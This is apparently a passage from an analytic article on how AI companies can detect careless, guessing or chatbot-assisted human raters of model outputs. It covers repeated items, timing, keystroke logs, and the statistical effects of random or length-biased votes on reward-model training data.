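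Time is much less useful for showing whether a rater looked anything up. On the paracetamol item, reading, scoring and writing take 3.5 minutes, so a rater who does only those will pass any test based on reading speed. If the company raises the minimum to the 13.5 minutes that a careful generalist needs, it will flag a pharmacist who checks all five claims and finishes in 5.5 minutes. Minimum times should therefore differ by type of item and rater. Even then, raters who learn about a minimum can leave the item open until that time has passed.

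A log of opened sources comes closer to measuring checking. But a rater who approves the paracetamol answer without opening the dosage leaflet may already know the subject or have looked it up on a phone, and a rater who opens the leaflet may not read it. The company can ask raters to mark the passage that settles each claim, as the professional annotators in the Japanese fact-checking study did. Marking a passage is harder to fake than clicking a link, although a rater could use a chatbot to find a likely passage quickly.

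Both signs work better for comparing groups of ratings than for judging one person. Suppose a company bans skipping, and on items that raters often used to skip, the share of ratings made in less than the minimum reading time rises from 5 to 20 percent. If that share hardly changes on other items, the ban has probably added guesses, though nobody can say exactly which ratings are guesses.

### Asking the same rater twice

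Instead of relying on an expert, Liu and colleagues repeat some items and count how often a rater's two answers match. Let $\eta$ again be the chance that the rater treats an item carefully instead of flipping a coin. Careful raters also change their minds sometimes, so their answers differ with probability $\delta/2$. The chance of a match is

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

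If $\delta$ is 0.1, a fully careful rater gives matching answers 95 percent of the time, a rater who is careful on 80 percent of items gives them 86 percent of the time, and a coin flipper 50 percent. With eight repeated items, the fully careful rater has a 94 percent chance of at least seven matches, compared with 3.5 percent for the coin flipper. It takes about 64 repeats to distinguish the fully careful rater from the one who is careful on 80 percent of items.

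The formula assumes that a rater who is careful the first time will also be careful the second time. If the rater instead decides each time whether to be careful, $\eta^2$ replaces $\eta$. The rater who is careful on 80 percent of items then gives matching answers only 79 percent of the time, and the company will estimate that they are careful on only 64 percent.

The test has a big advantage over asking an expert, because raters with unusual tastes can pass it. But where careful people are split 60 to 40, they may also be less sure of their own views. If their repeated answers match only 70 percent of the time, $\delta$ is 0.6, and telling them from coin flippers takes about 47 repeats. That is still far fewer than the roughly 4,900 answers an expert would have to inspect.

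The test's main weakness is its assumption that all careless raters answer at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer will give matching answers every time and look more reliable than most careful raters. Someone who copies a chatbot's verdicts will also do well if the chatbot is consistent.

Raters can also pass a repeated-item check by remembering their first answer. To make that harder, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project.

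### Changing the order or the wording

Some raters always click the same side of the screen. If the company randomises the order of the answers, a rater should choose the left one about half the time. Over 200 items, chance alone would put only about 5 percent of raters outside 43 to 57 percent. Raters can avoid detection by varying which side they click.

Raters who always choose the longer answer also pass, because the longer answer appears on both sides equally often. The company can detect this habit without anyone knowing which answer is better. It can show some raters the original pair and others the same pair with empty phrases added to the shorter answer. If the shorter answer gets a larger share of the votes when padded, length is affecting the ratings.

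Comparing a rater's scores for differently worded versions of the same request can also show how much the rater responds to surface features. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people on Prolific to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of these prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7 percent of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

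The rate of large differences was 5 percent for a pair that most raters considered harmless and 24 percent for the reactor pair. Some raters may not have understood the technical terms. Others may have thought that "ignoring alarms," which appeared in only one version, made that request worse. A rater can pass this test without much reading by giving every prompt about reactors a 90.

### Written explanations

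A written reason can show that a rater didn't understand the item. For example, if a rater gives an answer full marks for accuracy but writes that its two-hour gap between paracetamol doses is too short, either the rating or the reason is wrong. Tamber and colleagues required reasons of a minimum length and warned raters about contradictions. They also had a language model flag vague reasons, reviewed raters who had many flags, and removed all ratings from those they confirmed as low-quality.

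The human review matters because a careful rater may write badly or in a second language. Someone who ran both functions may still give a vague reason such as "A is more accurate", and a rater who gives a detailed reason may have copied it from a chatbot.

### Ratings made with AI tools

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that published estimates of how often people use AI when they answer online studies range from 0 to 35 percent. The study surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and compared the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of 712,930 Prolific submissions. It found that AI-assisted submissions were rare and highly concentrated, but that researchers routinely approved them. ChatGPT histories don't show the use of other chatbots, so they may understate AI use.

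Estimates have been higher for tasks that require writing. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a 2025 study in which 34 percent of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. They also surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI for parts of the survey itself.

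How often participants use AI also seems to depend on which company supplies them. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found text likely not written by a human in fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16 percent of 400 responses from a 13th. Prolific funded the study and created the detection tool, so it has an interest in the result. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* cites a 2025 study in which Prolific data seemed comparable to laboratory data, while most responses from Mechanical Turk suggested AI assistance.

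Most of these figures come from surveys and writing tasks, so they don't show how many raters of AI outputs use a chatbot. Using one saves less effort when the task is to click A or B than when it is to write a paragraph. But a rater who can't skip a niche cardiology question has a good reason to ask a chatbot.

Detection of AI-written responses is unreliable. Among the 44 researchers who had noticed them, 28 relied on writing style, 28 on unusually fast completion, and only five on automated detectors. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude from earlier research that reliably identifying AI-assisted free text isn't yet feasible.

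Keystroke records give more direct evidence. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed three Prolific studies from 2025 with 928 participants and flagged people who pasted text or typed far fewer keys than their answers required. Pasting alone proves little, since someone may draft an answer in another program. CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms* reports that nearly half the respondents in research at the Max Planck Institute copied and pasted their answers, which makes AI use likely but doesn't establish how many used it. Keystroke records can also miss a rater who retypes a chatbot's explanation, and a rater who only clicks to choose a response leaves no text to examine.

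Prolific reports that in its own testing, one set of AI checks wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of human responses, and 98.7 percent of the responses it flagged involved AI. That share would be much lower where AI use is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses involve AI and the checks catch 90 of them. They would also flag about 59 of the 9,900 human responses, so only about 60 percent of the flags would be correct. Prolific's newer bot checks caught all five AI agents it tried, but they look for automated environments, so a person who gets an answer from a chatbot and clicks on it would probably pass.

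AI use doesn't always make a rating uninformed. A rater who asks a chatbot to find the paracetamol leaflet and then reads it has checked the answer, but one who copies the chatbot's verdict has not. If three raters copy that verdict, the company pays for three ratings and gets only one opinion. The company should tell raters which uses of AI it allows and let them disclose AI use without losing pay. Nine of the 44 researchers had learned about AI use from workers who volunteered the information.

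### Monitoring raters at work

A company can also watch the work itself through time tracking or screen monitoring. A screen recording can show that a rater copied an item into a chatbot or had the leaflet open at the right paragraph, but not what the rater did on a phone or how closely they read.

The effects raters have reported mostly involve time pressure, as in the earlier accounts from a Google rater and a freelancer, but these individual cases don't show how monitoring affects checking in general. The effect probably depends on what the company does with the records. Raters have a reason to skip lookups when managers complain about slow work, and a reason to open sources when managers ask about unopened ones.

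The company can limit the intrusion by recording a small random sample of work with raters' consent and not using the recordings for discipline. It could then see how often a short rating time or an unopened source means that the rater didn't check, and set its thresholds accordingly.

### Why inconsistent ratings can be honest

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They compared similar items rated by the same person and counted scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. They found that 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM and 36 percent of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure probably overstates the problem, because the responses differed in about half of its 136 inconsistent pairs, and raters may have had good reason to score those differently.

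In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The researchers sorted these cases by what probably went wrong:

| Likely explanation | Share of the 44 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater had no real preference | 57% | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the rater formed a view on the spot | 32% | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
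| Measurement artifact: the rater seems to have misread or misunderstood the task | 9% | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 2% | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The percentages apply only to cases already selected for large differences, so they don't mean that 57 percent of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also relies on the researchers' judgment about whether an item gave people anything to have a preference about.

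More checking would probably have helped with the repeated prompt, because the failure was obvious to anyone who read the reply. It wouldn't have helped with the greeting, and it would have helped only partly with the Kanye reply. A rater could read that reply closely twice, find it balanced the first time and evasive the second, and honestly give it different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and rated clear items consistently.

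Weak preferences can look like low effort even without repeated items, so Cai and Li's method can give a careful user a low attentiveness estimate.

Raters can also disagree for reasons other than carelessness. Tamber and colleagues asked raters whether an AI agent's message left out relevant information, but showed them only two candidate messages and not the emails and documents the agent had used. Agreement on this question was just 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute this mostly to how rarely raters marked anything as missing, but even careful raters could not have noticed a fact that both messages omitted.

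### What happened when researchers filtered inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues studied how rater inconsistency affects group verdicts. For each PluriHarms rater, they measured how much the rater's scores varied within a topic, such as child harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores varied as much within a topic as across topics. They then split the raters at the median ratio into a more consistent and a less consistent half.

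The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes this gap as a shift in mean ratings caused by filtering. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

The researchers also simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. The 18.6 percent of flipped verdicts mentioned earlier comes from these panels. The paper's appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The total is 28 of 150, or 18.7 percent, so the 18.6 percent figure may combine both comparisons. If so, keeping only the more consistent raters flipped about 11 percent of verdicts.

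The flips show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a rater who judges each prompt on its details may give very different scores within one topic and look less consistent than someone who gives every prompt about child harm a 90 without reading further. The second rater will also tend to give higher scores. Guessing could also explain part of the gap, because random scores average 50. If careful raters average 63, guessers will seem lenient even though they have no view.

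Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by consistency improves reward models.

### How guesses affect training data

Suppose 80 percent of informed raters prefer answer A, but 40 percent of all ratings are random. The observed share for A is

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

On the Bradley–Terry scale, A's lead falls from $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ to $\ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75$. A still wins, but its margin over an even split shrinks from 30 to 18 percentage points, or to 0.6 of its original size. To measure an effect that is 0.6 times as large with the same relative precision, a company needs about

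$$\frac{1}{0.6^2} \approx 2.8$$

times as many ratings. This assumes that individual votes are equally noisy in both cases, which is roughly true when raters are closely divided. For this item, votes also vary more at 68 percent than at 80 percent, which brings the figure to about 3.8.

More ratings make the estimate of 0.75 more precise but don't bring it back to 1.39. To correct it, the company must estimate the share of random ratings. The correction matters even though A stays ahead, because when raters guess more about some qualities than others, random guesses can bias a reward model toward qualities that are easy to see. Suppose accuracy is worth a true lead of 1.39 points and tidy layout a lead of 0.85, and a reward model adds the two together. An accurate but untidy answer should then score higher than a tidy but inaccurate one. If 40 percent of raters guess about accuracy but everyone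 can see the layout, the model learns 0.75 for accuracy and still 0.85 for layout, so it scores the tidy, inaccurate answer higher.

As in the median example, raters whose guesses lean one way can outvote informed raters, and collecting more ratings won't correct the result. Suppose the 40 percent who don't check all choose the longer answer. When the better answer is shorter, it gets votes only from informed raters, and these make up $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48$ percent of the total.

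When the better answer is longer, it gets 88 percent, and its lead is 1.99 points instead of 1.39. A reward model trained on equal numbers of both cases would give an answer about 1.04 points for being longer and about 0.96 for being better. The company could estimate the effect of length separately, as Search Arena did, and subtract it from the scores, but this would also remove any credit that longer answers deserve for being more complete.

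### Discarding, down-weighting and rating again

In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 57 percent of the researchers who had noticed AI-written responses excluded them. Others labelled them or analysed them separately, and 14 percent kept them without special treatment. Some also rejected submissions or blocked workers, which can punish people who did nothing wrong when the signs of AI writing are unreliable.

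Discarding works well when a rater contributes almost nothing but noise. Down-weighting keeps more information when a rater is attentive part of the time. The table shows how many fully attentive ratings a pair of ratings is worth when one rater is fully attentive and the other is attentive with probability $\eta$ and otherwise guesses at random. Assuming again that votes are equally noisy, the pair is worth $(1+\eta)^2/2$ if both ratings count equally and $1+\eta^2$ if the second is weighted by $\eta$.

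| How often the second rater is attentive | Count both equally | Discard the second | Weight the second by attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 20% of the time | 0.72 | 1 | 1.04 |
| 40% of the time | 0.98 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 70% of the time | 1.45 | 1 | 1.49 |

Weighting is always at least as good in the table, but in practice the company has to estimate attentiveness. For a rater who is careful on 80 percent of items, an estimate from 20 repeats would typically be off by about 0.17. Weighting also fails with raters who always choose the longer answer, because they pass the repetition test and get full weight.

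If raters rush mainly on long items, discarding individual rushed ratings also leaves the fewest votes on the items that take longest to check. Letting raters skip items freely has a similar effect, but when ratings are discarded, the company has already paid for them.

Having someone else rate the item costs more but can replace a biased guess with an informed rating. The new raters need better conditions, such as more time or the relevant passages, or they may guess in the same way. Tamber and colleagues collected extra ratings where raters disagreed without a clear majority. A company should also have a random sample of the items on which everyone agreed rated again, since raters who all judge by length will agree with each other.

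All three methods can suppress minority views if the company treats disagreement with the majority as a sign of carelessness, as can golden questions with contested answers. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Li and colleagues argue that such disagreement isn't simply noise. The traits they measured explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores, or 7 percent when combined with each other, so people with the same background still differed widely.

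Self-consistency is a safer basis for filtering, because people who hold an unusual view can hold it consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so this filter is less likely to remove a whole group. The company has reason to review the work of a rater who contradicts themselves on clear items. If most raters contradict themselves on the same item, it is better to rewrite or drop the item.

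A company can test a filter by training one reward model on all its ratings and another on the filtered ones, then comparing how well each predicts the choices of people who had enough time and sources to check the outputs. Those people should have varied backgrounds, because a panel that shares the majority's views would make a filter that removes minority views look like an improvement.
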